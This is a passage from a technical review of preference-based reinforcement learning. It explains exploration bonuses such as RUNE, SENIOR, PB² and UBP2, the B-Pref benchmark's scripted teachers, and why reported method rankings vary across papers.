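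*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, a method that builds a ranked list of clips from ordinary two-clip questions. It places each new clip by binary search. To insert an eighth clip into a list of seven, the system first compares it with the middle one, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Three answers are enough to determine how the new clip compares with all seven others. In practice LiRE got about 11 labelled pairs from each answer, but the additional pairs follow from answers the teacher has already given, so this isn't 11 times the information. The clips are also less varied, because LiRE used about one new clip for every two answers, while separate pairs use two per answer.

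LiRE also changes the preference predictor. It makes every reward positive and uses the share $\hat R(\sigma^1)/(\hat R(\sigma^1)+\hat R(\sigma^2))$ as the probability that $\sigma^1$ is preferred, without the exponentials. With 500 answers and six runs per task, the success rate on closing a box was 10 per cent for a standard reward model, 23 with lists alone, 11 with the new formula alone and 52 with both. On turning a dial, the formula alone raised success from 50 to 77 per cent, and lists added only 2 points. Averaged over eight Meta-World tasks, LiRE reached 75 per cent, against 62 for an earlier method that used the same formula but much shorter lists.

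Luu and colleagues tested LiRE with ten labels, and it matched or beat VOTP on five of the eight datasets without a video network. It fell far behind on the Hopper replay data (52 against 91) and on sliding a plate (38 against 58). Ten answers can order only five or six clips, which gives 10 to 15 pairs, so the lists can't have added much in this test. The new formula may explain most of LiRE's result, and SURF or PEBBLE could adopt it without asking the teacher more questions.

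## RUNE: exploring where the reward model is unsure

Most of the methods described so far work with behaviour that the agent has already produced. If a robot arm has never gripped a door handle, no clip in the replay buffer shows a grip, and the reward model has no data from which to learn how to reward one. RUNE, short for "reward uncertainty for exploration", therefore changes what the agent does between feedback sessions by adding a small bonus to its reward for steps on which the reward models' predictions differ, so that the next session has more informative clips to choose from.

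RUNE's exploration bonus differs from asking the teacher about uncertain clips. Suppose the reward models disagree about pulling a handle sideways, and the arm has done so twice by accident. Choosing queries by disagreement can find the few clips that contain those two moments. RUNE's bonus leads the arm to pull sideways again, in different ways, so the teacher can later compare a good pull with a bad one. RUNE uses both techniques, since it is built on a version of PEBBLE that chooses its queries by disagreement.

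### The bonus

For each step, RUNE adds the spread of the ensemble's rewards to their average:

$$r_t^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three models' rewards, and $\beta_t$ is a weight that starts at $\beta_0$ and shrinks by a fraction $\rho$ at every training step. Liang and colleagues set $\beta_0$ to 0.05 and tried 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for $\rho$.

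Suppose the three models give a step rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.09+0+0.09)/3}$, or about 0.245. At the starting weight the bonus is about 0.012, so the agent receives 0.512 instead of 0.5. Even the largest possible disagreement between three rewards in the range from −1 to 1 gives a bonus of only 0.047. The bonus can change which of two actions has the higher reward when their learned rewards are similar, but it can't outweigh a clear difference. The weight also decays, halving about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps depending on which of the three decay rates is used. At the fastest rate, almost none of it remains after 10,000 steps.

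The bonus makes sense only while the teacher is still answering and can correct rewards that are too high. After the last session, an agent that seeks out uncertain rewards may settle on a mistake. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which deals with language models, describes methods that use disagreement in the opposite way, subtracting a penalty for uncertain rewards while training the policy.

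RUNE measures the spread of the models' predicted rewards, which can be large even when the models predict the same winner in every comparison. Suppose three models give a good stride rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a mediocre one 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. Each model gives the good stride twice the reward, but the good stride also earns twice the bonus because the models use different scales. The bonus then slightly exaggerates the learned reward and does little to encourage exploration. A difference in the models' zero points is less harmful because it adds the same bonus to every step.

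### Why both terms need relabelling

PEBBLE recomputes the stored rewards after each feedback session, and RUNE also recomputes the bonus. Suppose the teacher has now judged several clips like the one in the example, and the models' rewards for the step move to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The mean falls to 0.35 and the standard deviation to 0.04. If RUNE updated only the mean, the old bonus would keep drawing the agent back to behavior that the teacher had already judged.

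The replay buffer stores the two terms separately. Both stay fixed between sessions because the reward models don't change, so SAC only has to multiply the second term by the current weight $\beta_t$ when it samples a step. RUNE needs no additional networks, so it takes less compute than exploration methods that have to train a model of the environment.

### Comparison with other exploration bonuses

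Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes and five runs per setting. They compared it with PEBBLE alone and with three other bonuses added to PEBBLE:

- *State entropy* rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has visited. PEBBLE uses the same idea before the first question, but here the bonus continues during training on the task.
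- *Dynamics disagreement* trains five networks to predict the next state and rewards steps on which their predictions differ.
- *Prediction error* trains one such network and rewards steps that it predicts badly.

All three made PEBBLE learn faster, and RUNE learned fastest on every task in the comparison. This supports the idea that an agent should explore what the teacher might care about, rather than anything unfamiliar. For example, a robot arm that earns a bonus for unpredictable outcomes could spend its time knocking objects over, even after the reward models have learned to give this a low reward.

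The comparison may still favour RUNE. Liang and colleagues tried the same three decay rates for every bonus and reported the best result, but they started every bonus at a weight of 0.05. The bonuses measure a distance between states, a prediction error and a spread of rewards, which have different units, so a weight that suits one may be much too large or too small for another.

### Success rates with fewer labels

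To test feedback efficiency, Liang and colleagues gave each method two feedback budgets per task and measured the success rate at the end of training. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five runs, where a success rate of 1 means the arm always completes the task. PrefPPO is the on-policy method from *B-Pref*.

| Task | Queries | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Added to PEBBLE* | | | |
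| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep into a target | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweep into a target | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
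| Close a door | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Close a door | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Close a window | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| *Added to PrefPPO* | | | |
| Press a button | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

Averaged over the six PEBBLE tasks, halving the number of labels lowered PEBBLE's success rate from 0.90 to 0.82 and RUNE's from 0.97 to 0.95. RUNE with half the labels did slightly better than PEBBLE with all of them. Adding RUNE also never made results worse.

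But several of the gains are smaller than the spread between runs. With 5,000 queries for unlocking a door, RUNE leads by 0.14, and both standard deviations are at least 0.40. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so five runs can have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40 only if four always succeed and one always fails. PEBBLE has that mean and standard deviation for closing a door with 500 queries and for sweeping with 10,000, so RUNE's whole advantage on each task comes from one failed PEBBLE run. If the two methods were equally good and one of the ten runs failed, the failed run would be PEBBLE's half the time.

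Tuning adds to the doubt, because RUNE was tuned over three decay rates while PEBBLE kept its original settings. With a standard deviation of 0.40 across runs, the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 0.18. Even if the decay rate made no difference, the best of three means would be about 0.15 too high on average, which is roughly RUNE's lead on the door-unlocking task. RUNE probably helps on some tasks, since the results all point the same way, but we can't tell from this table by how much.

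The PrefPPO test shows that the bonus can also work without a replay buffer. But it covers only one task, and the gains of 0.18 and 0.16 are again no larger than the spread between runs.

Liang and colleagues ran two further tests, each on a single task. When they cut each feedback session from 50 queries to 10 on a window-closing task, PEBBLE's final success rate dropped sharply, while RUNE's stayed high. On a door-opening task, RUNE learned at similar speeds with ensembles of three, five and seven reward models. This is surprising, because seven models should direct exploration better than three. The bonus may be so small that it doesn't need to be precise, or the task may be too easy to reveal a difference, since PEBBLE alone reached a success rate of 1 on it with 4,000 queries.

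### Whether the reward model improved

If RUNE works as intended, its reward model should end up closer to the true reward. Liang and colleagues measured the difference with the *EPIC distance*, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Comparing the rewards number by number would be misleading, because two functions can differ at every step and still lead to the same behaviour. One may be twice the other, or one may include *potential shaping*, which gives every state a score $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long episode these additions cancel, apart from the score of the starting state, which the agent can't change, so the best policy stays the same.

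EPIC, which stands for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", removes these differences in two steps. It first converts each reward function $R$ into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. The average reward for leaving $s$ contains $-\Phi(s)$, so subtracting it cancels that part of the shaping. The term for leaving $s'$ cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, which ignores scale, and turns it into a distance:

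$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

For opening a door, RUNE's reward models came closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, and did so earlier in training. This supports the proposed mechanism, but how much it says about the agent depends on the sampled steps. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on one reward $R_B$ loses at most

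$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

of the best possible return under the other reward $R_A$. The factor $K$ is large if the sample rarely includes the steps that good policies take. At a discount of 0.99, the distance is already multiplied by 1,600 before $K$ and the size of the reward come in. Liang and colleagues sampled steps from a random policy, and an arm moving at random seldom grips a handle. Their distance therefore mostly compares rewards for waving in empty space. RUNE's broader exploration might make its reward model more accurate there without helping the arm open the door.

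Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, also object that EPIC evaluates rewards for impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, because it draws $S$ and $S'$ independently. A learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong for moves that never occurred in training. Their proposed distance, which draws the next state from a model of the environment, predicted agents' performance better than EPIC did in two simulated environments. The objection applies less to RUNE, whose reward models take only a state and an action as input, not the next state.

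### How RUNE did in other groups' tests

Later comparisons found smaller and less consistent gains. In the *SENIOR* experiments, RUNE averaged a 60 per cent success rate over the six Meta-World tasks, against 53 for PEBBLE alone. Adding RUNE to Meta-Reward-Net raised its average from 54 to 70 per cent. The results varied greatly by task. RUNE's success rate was 60 per cent at opening a window, against 20 for PEBBLE, but 54 per cent at locking a door, against 82 for PEBBLE.

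A map of the states each agent visited in the experiments may help explain the door-locking result. It shows that RUNE's agent did not particularly explore the area around the lock. The reward models can disagree about many movements that have nothing to do with the lock, and the bonus rewards those as well.

RUNE seems to do better than similar methods when the teacher makes mistakes. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RUNE, PEBBLE, SURF and RIME on the Cheetah running task, using labels with several kinds of errors. RUNE tended to be the most stable.

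### SENIOR: exploring near what the teacher preferred

SENIOR's bonus directs the agent towards places that the preferred clips often show but that the agent has rarely visited. The method estimates two densities for each gripper position $p$. One, $f_P$, comes from the clips with preference labels, and the other, $f_E$, from the agent's recent experience. The bonus depends on their ratio:

$$g(p) = \frac{f_P(p)}{f_E(p)}$$

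SENIOR rescales this ratio to between 0 and 1 and adds it to the learned reward, with a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays as in RUNE. A position near the lock with a preference density of 0.6 and a visit density of 0.2 has a ratio of 3. A position in a far corner with densities of 0.01 and 0.1 has a ratio of 0.1, so it gets only a small bonus even though the agent seldom goes there. RUNE would reward the corner if the reward models' predictions for it differed.

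By 200,000 steps, SENIOR's agent was concentrating its exploration around the lock. Combined with PEBBLE, SENIOR had an average success rate 26 points above RUNE's, but part of that lead comes from its choice of queries. Unlike RUNE's bonus, SENIOR's can only lead the agent towards positions that already appear in labelled clips. If no clip yet shows the gripper near the lock, the bonus won't steer it there. The bonus also depends only on the gripper's position, so turning the lock earns no more than hovering beside it.

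The researchers also transferred policies trained in simulation to a physical robot arm. They gave the best policy from each method's runs 20 attempts at each of four tasks (opening and closing a door and a box). On average, SENIOR on top of Meta-Reward-Net succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts, compared with 44 per cent for RUNE and 34 per cent for PEBBLE. RUNE on top of Meta-Reward-Net, which is the fairer comparison, reached 58 per cent.

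### PB²: several agents instead of one

An agent that asks the teacher only about its recent behaviour can settle too early on one interpretation of the teacher's preferences. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows this happening to QPA in a navigation task. After four answers the reward model favoured the upper left, and after 20 the agent was still stuck there, away from the region with the highest true reward.

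PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model. An anchor agent maximises the learned reward alone. The other two also earn a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(i \mid s)$ that agent $i$ produced it, and agent $i$ receives

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

If the discriminator can't tell three agents apart, it gives each a probability of one third, and the logarithm is −1.10. If agent 2 goes somewhere the others don't and the probability rises to 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11. With $\lambda = 0.25$, which Driss and colleagues used for locomotion, this change raises the bonus by 0.25 per step, about 20 times RUNE's bonus in the earlier example. PB² gives the bonus only while an agent's learned return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, so that the agents don't become different but useless.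 After each feedback session, the other agents copy the anchor's networks and adapt to the new reward before the bonus returns.

In PB², the teacher compares clips from different agents, which should differ visibly. On Walker, with a scripted teacher that answered at random whenever two clips' total rewards were within 10 per cent of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750, against 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. PB² and QPA were about level with a teacher that never erred, so PB²'s advantage, at least on locomotion, comes mainly from asking questions that are easier to answer.

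Driss and colleagues allowed only 4 to 20 queries on the two navigation tasks and averaged five runs. With four queries on the simpler task, PB² scored −211, RUNE −360 and PEBBLE −324, where higher is better. With 20 queries in the maze, PB² scored 146, RUNE 90 and PEBBLE 98. But PB² had the lowest score in the maze with eight queries, and scores often varied widely between runs. RUNE scored below PEBBLE in six of the eight settings, so its bonus gave no visible benefit with so few labels.

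In another experiment, Driss and colleagues replaced the diversity bonus with an ordinary reward ensemble, giving each agent its own reward model. If the models captured the real uncertainty about the teacher's preferences, the agents should have behaved differently from one another. Instead, their paths overlapped heavily, and on locomotion they did about as well as QPA. This suggests that ensemble members trained on the same labels agree too much, which would also make their disagreement a weak guide for RUNE's exploration.

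### UBP2: planning towards uncertainty

RUNE calculates its bonus for steps the agent has already taken, so the agent has to come across an uncertain state, or one like it, before the bonus can draw it back. A planner with a model of the environment can look for uncertain states in advance. UBP2, the planning method that Nabail and colleagues published in June 2026, does this with ensembles for the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value. It looks for the sequence of $H$ actions with the highest score:

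$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward, $\mu^q$ is the predicted long-term value after the last planned step, and the three $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties of the reward, the dynamics and the value. UBP2 adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically during training. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Once the feedback budget runs out, UBP2 stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy, so it doesn't seek out uncertainty that the teacher can no longer correct.

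Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on ten Meta-World tasks, with 5 to 15 runs per task. They averaged the success rate over a million steps of training, so a method scored higher if it learned sooner. UBP2 reached 76 per cent, RUNE 61 and Meta-Reward-Net 62. UBP2 beat RUNE on nine of the ten tasks, with the largest leads on opening a drawer (78 against 36) and unlocking a door (86 against 56). They tuned UBP2's planning horizon for each task, which probably helped. A version of UBP2 that used no uncertainty terms in planning or in choosing queries reached 63 per cent, hardly more than RUNE, so the dynamics model alone doesn't explain the gain.

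Reward uncertainty contributed little to UBP2's performance. When Nabail and colleagues removed only that term from the score, the average fell from 76.1 to 75.5. With only one of the three terms, the average was 67.7 for reward uncertainty, 70.8 for dynamics uncertainty and 72.5 for value uncertainty. These tests used five runs per task, and the differences are small compared with the variation on the harder tasks. Even so, they don't fit well with the earlier result that reward disagreement is a better bonus than dynamics disagreement. This may be partly because UBP2 plans with its dynamics model, so collecting data where that model is weak improves every later decision, whereas RUNE has no dynamics model to improve.

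## How the methods are compared and what the comparisons show

RUNE's lead over PEBBLE shrank, and on some tasks disappeared, when other groups ran both methods. Other methods have had similar reversals. Knowing how researchers run and score these comparisons helps in judging which gains are real.

### The usual experiment

Nearly every paper uses the same design. The researchers pick a few simulated tasks, set a feedback budget for each and let a scripted teacher answer the queries. They test the current policy at regular intervals during training and record its true return or success rate. *SENIOR*, for example, uses ten episodes for each test. The researchers plot these scores against the number of environment steps to get a *learning curve*. They train each method five or ten times from different random starts, then draw the average curve with a shaded band around it.

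The same plot usually shows a reference curve for SAC trained on the true reward. Papers compute the shaded bands differently. *SENIOR* shades one standard deviation. In the STAR paper, Bai and colleagues shade a 78 per cent confidence interval, which for five runs is little more than half as wide as a 95 per cent interval. The same runs can therefore look much more consistent in one paper than in another.

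### B-Pref's tasks and teachers

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref in 2021 because preference-based reinforcement learning had no commonly used benchmark, which made it hard to compare results across papers. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* calls it the first benchmark that allows consistent evaluation without expensive human feedback. An earlier suite, DERAIL, covered only simple diagnostic tasks.

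B-Pref has four tasks, two from DMControl (making the Walker and the Quadruped walk) and two from Meta-World (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target). The agent observes positions and velocities instead of images, and the true rewards are *dense*, meaning that the agent earns reward for partial progress at every step. Lee and colleagues chose this setup because images and rare rewards add separate difficulties, such as learning to see or to explore. The budgets are 500 to 2,000 queries for the DMControl tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for the Meta-World tasks.

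Six scripted teachers answer the queries. All of them follow one formula, which extends the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\sigma^1)-G(\sigma^2))}}, \qquad G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $H$ is the length of the clip, $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the early steps get. Three more settings are the probability $\epsilon$ that the teacher gives the wrong answer by accident and two thresholds, one for skipping a query and one for declaring a tie. Each of the other teachers differs from the oracle in only one way, so the effect of each difference can be measured separately.

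| Teacher | Setting | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, thresholds 0 | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | Picks at random, with better odds for the better clip |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Gives the opposite answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards the query if both clips have low totals |
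| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Answers "equal" if the totals are close |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |

The stochastic teacher picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 1, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. For the myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 per cent of the total weight.

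The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves. Both equal a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over the length of a clip:

$$\delta = 0.1 \cdot \frac{H}{T}\,\bar R$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\bar R$ is the policy's average return. A Walker that earns 600 in 1,000 steps earns 30 in an average 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3. The Equal teacher then calls two clips tied if their totals differ by less than 3, and the Skip teacher discards a pair if neither clip reaches 3. When the same Walker earned only 40 per episode, the threshold was 0.2.

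Lee and colleagues tied these thresholds to the agent's return because reward scales differ between tasks. But they left $\beta$ at 1 on every task, so the stochastic teacher makes fewer errors on tasks with larger rewards. A method's loss of performance under this teacher therefore can't be compared directly between tasks.

Other groups also change the teachers when they adopt them. Metcalf and colleagues, who tested REED on B-Pref's setup, describe a Skip teacher that discards a random 10 per cent of the queries. This only makes the dataset smaller, whereas B-Pref's original Skip teacher removes pairs in which neither segment shows much of the desired behaviour.

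### Summarising several runs

B-Pref scores an agent by its normalised return (1 means it does as well as an agent trained on the true reward) or, on the two manipulation tasks, by its success rate. Lee and colleagues run each setting ten times and report the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the runs.

Suppose eight runs score 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The interquartile mean drops the lowest two and the highest two and averages the rest:

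$$\frac{0.7+0.8+0.8+0.9}{4} = 0.80$$

The plain mean is 0.725, mainly because one run scored 0.1. The other seven average 0.81. The median is 0.8, but it uses only the two middle runs, so it tends to vary more from one experiment to the next.

The interquartile mean is a good measure of how well a method usually does, but it can hide failures. On manipulation tasks, many runs succeed either nearly always or never. If six of eight runs always succeed and two always fail, the interquartile mean is 1.0 and the plain mean is 0.75. Someone who plans to train a single robot would want to know about the one-in-four chance of failure. Lee and colleagues also publish the mean and the median, so readers can check for such failures.

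They add a 95 per cent confidence interval by *bootstrapping*. A program draws ten runs at random from the ten real ones, allowing repeats, and computes the interquartile mean of the draw. It repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. With few runs, the interval can still be too optimistic, because the sample may not include a failure that happens once in twenty runs.

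### PEBBLE against the on-policy baseline

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their on-policy version of the 2017 method, after tuning both for each task. With the oracle teacher, whose answers are always correct, PEBBLE scored higher in most environments, and its lead was largest on the two manipulation tasks. On Quadruped, however, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle did. The oracle has to choose even when two clips are nearly equal or both useless, and those choices seem to teach the reward model little.

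Metcalf and colleagues later ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO ten times per setting. Their manipulation results agree with B-Pref's. With 20,000 queries and the oracle, PEBBLE scored 0.72 on pressing a button and 0.53 on sweeping, while PrefPPO scored 0.18 and 0.16. PrefPPO seems to be ahead on locomotion. On Walker, it scored 1.0 to PEBBLE's 0.85 with 1,000 queries, and 0.51 to PEBBLE's 0.21 with 50 queries.

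The likely explanation is that the PrefPPO scores were divided by the return of PPO trained on the true reward, since an on-policy learner is unlikely to keep pace with SAC on Walker throughout training. If so, a score of 1.0 means that PrefPPO did as well from comparisons as PPO did from the true reward, not that it walked better than PEBBLE.

Metcalf and colleagues also use a different normalised return. They divide the agent's return by the reference agent's return at each point in training, then average these ratios over the run. Suppose the reference agent earns 100, 400 and 900 at three checkpoints, and the preference-based agent earns 200, 400 and 810. The ratios are 2, 1 and 0.9, and their average is 1.3, although the preference-based agent finished 10 per cent below the reference agent. Scores above 1 in their results may therefore reflect a fast start.

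### What later re-runs found

Since 2024, three papers have re-run several of the older methods with a scripted teacher that never errs and reported the results as numbers. Each paper also introduces a new method (REED, SENIOR and STAR), so its authors had a reason to want their own method to beat the older ones, but little reason to favor one older method over another. STAR is the exception because two of its authors, Fengshuo Bai and Yaodong Yang, also worked on Meta-Reward-Net.

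The three groups score agents differently, so scores are best compared within a row of the table. Metcalf and colleagues report the return relative to SAC, averaged over training. *SENIOR* reports the success rate after a million steps. Bai and colleagues report a score relative to SAC's, averaged over three tasks.

| Task | Queries | Runs | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
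| *Metcalf and colleagues* | | | | | | | |
| Walker, walk | 500 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | – |
| Walker, walk | 50 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | – |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | – |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 or 0.31 | – |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | – |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | – |
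| Press a button | 10,000 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – |
| Press a button | 2,500 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | – |
| Sweep into a target | 10,000 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | – |
| Sweep into a target | 2,500 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | – |
| *SENIOR* | | | | | | | |
| Lock a door | 250 | 5 | 0.82 | – | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Close a window | 250 | 5 | 0.60 | – | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
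| Press a handle | 250 | 5 | 0.42 | – | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Open a window | 250 | 5 | 0.20 | – | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Open a door | 1,000 | 5 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Unlock a door | 1,000 | 5 | 0.52 | – | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| *Bai and colleagues* | | | | | | | |
| Three DMControl tasks | 100 to 1,000 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | – | 0.78 | – |
| Three Meta-World tasks | 100 to 4,000 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | – | 0.61 | – |

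One entry has two values because the REED paper is inconsistent. Its main table lists 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net on Quadruped with 50 labels and 0.31 for the contrastive version of REED. The detailed results in the appendix list the 0.83, with the same standard deviation, under REED. The abstract also reports 83 per cent for REED on this task, so the two entries in the main table were probably swapped. If so, the abstract is correct, and Meta-Reward-Net loses its most impressive result in the table.

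SURF has the best evidence of the four methods that Metcalf and colleagues tested. It beat PEBBLE on nine of the ten rows, and in about four of them the gap was clearly larger than chance would explain. The exception was Cheetah with 500 labels, where PEBBLE was the best of the four and SURF the worst. The results depended on the number of labels, since with 50 labels on Cheetah, SURF was the best and PEBBLE third. On Walker, the best and worst methods differed by 0.26 with 50 labels and by only 0.04 with 500.

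Bai and colleagues found the opposite, with SURF behind PEBBLE on both suites. Both groups used published code, and their budgets overlap. The difference may come from the tasks, from the scoring, since an average over training favours a method that learns early, or from how well SURF's settings suited the budgets. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. SURF probably helps when labels are scarce, but its advantage is less robust than the original paper suggested.

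RUNE and PEBBLE both average 0.46 in the tests by Metcalf and colleagues. RUNE scored about twice as high as PEBBLE on Quadruped with 500 labels, but clearly lower on Cheetah with 500 and on pressing a button. RUNE's results in *SENIOR* are just as uneven.

Meta-Reward-Net did best among the older methods in the STAR paper. In the *SENIOR* tests, run by an unconnected group, it showed no gain over PEBBLE on average (0.54 against 0.53), even though it should do especially well with budgets of 250 queries. The results for QPA also conflict. Hu and colleagues found it slightly better than PEBBLE at unlocking a door, but it was far behind in the *SENIOR* tests, which used half as many queries.

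In the *SENIOR* rows, each of the four methods scored best or tied for best on at least one task. The ranking also depends on when the methods are tested. On the window-opening task, RUNE alone succeeded more often than RUNE combined with Meta-Reward-Net after 500,000 steps (70 per cent against 62), but less often after a million (60 per cent against 78).

*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) also compares RUNE and SURF, with irrelevant numbers added to the agent's observations. RUNE had the higher return on Walker (339 against 284), SURF had the higher return on Cheetah (260 against 202), and they were almost equal on Quadruped. Both methods fell far short of their returns with clean observations, so the results are better evidence of how distraction affects them than of which method is better.

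### Why the rankings don't hold still

The methods are hard to compare, first because papers give the same task very different query budgets. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds learned corrections to a rough hand-written reward. For the same button-pressing task, it uses 2,000 queries when built on SURF and 100 when built on Meta-Reward-Net, taking both figures from the experiments that introduced those methods. B-Pref allows up to 20,000. A method that wins with 100 labels can lose with 10,000, so researchers can legitimately choose a budget that favors their own method.

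The problem is worse when there are few runs and their results vary widely. In the most extreme example, Li and colleagues tested PEBBLE on sweeping with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The average return was 850 and the standard deviation 934, which suggests that a few runs did very well and the rest barely learned. In the *SENIOR* tests, PEBBLE opened the window in 20 per cent of attempts at both checkpoints, which is what one successful run out of five would give, and a second successful run would have doubled its score.

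Suppose the success rate of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.4, as in several table rows in the RUNE paper. By a rough calculation, researchers then need about 28 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 between two methods at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a true gap of 0.1, they need about 250 runs of each. Comparing five methods on six tasks takes 840 training runs with 28 runs per method on each task, and 150 with five.

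Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this is a general problem in reinforcement learning. They find that rigorous benchmarking often needs more computation than researchers have, and that papers continue to make misleading or unsupported claims despite many calls for improvement. Alongside benchmarks, they recommend another kind of experiment, which can explain why a method helps even when it can't establish by how much. Some work on preference-based learning already does this on a small scale. For example, Hu and colleagues changed only PEBBLE's query rule and measured the effect.

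Baselines also change when competing papers rerun them. *ICPL* (2024), which uses language models to learn preferences from a few examples, compares itself with a weaker version of SURF that omits temporal cropping. In the *SENIOR* tests, PEBBLE chose its queries by entropy and RUNE by disagreement, so the difference in their results isn't due to the exploration bonus alone. Those tests also used 50-step clips on Meta-World, where B-Pref uses 25-step clips.

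It is harder to tell whether the methods were tuned equally well. *SENIOR* tried three decay rates for its own exploration bonus and reported the best result, as RUNE had done. For the other settings, it kept the values from the original papers. This may be less fair than it seems, because a setting that worked with 10,000 queries may work badly with 250, and only the new method had its settings chosen for the new budget. *SENIOR* reports that its method improved steadily with more queries while the others sometimes didn't, and attributes this to noisy feedback that other selection rules introduce. But the teacher never made mistakes in this test, so a drop with more labels may just be variation between five runs.

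The tasks change as well. *PAWS* (2026), which learns from stored behaviour, uses a version of Meta-World that randomises both the goal and the robot's starting position. This version also includes the target in the agent's observations and removes the history of the robot's movements. A success rate on its "sweep into" task isn't comparable with one from the original task of the same name.

### What a dense reward hides

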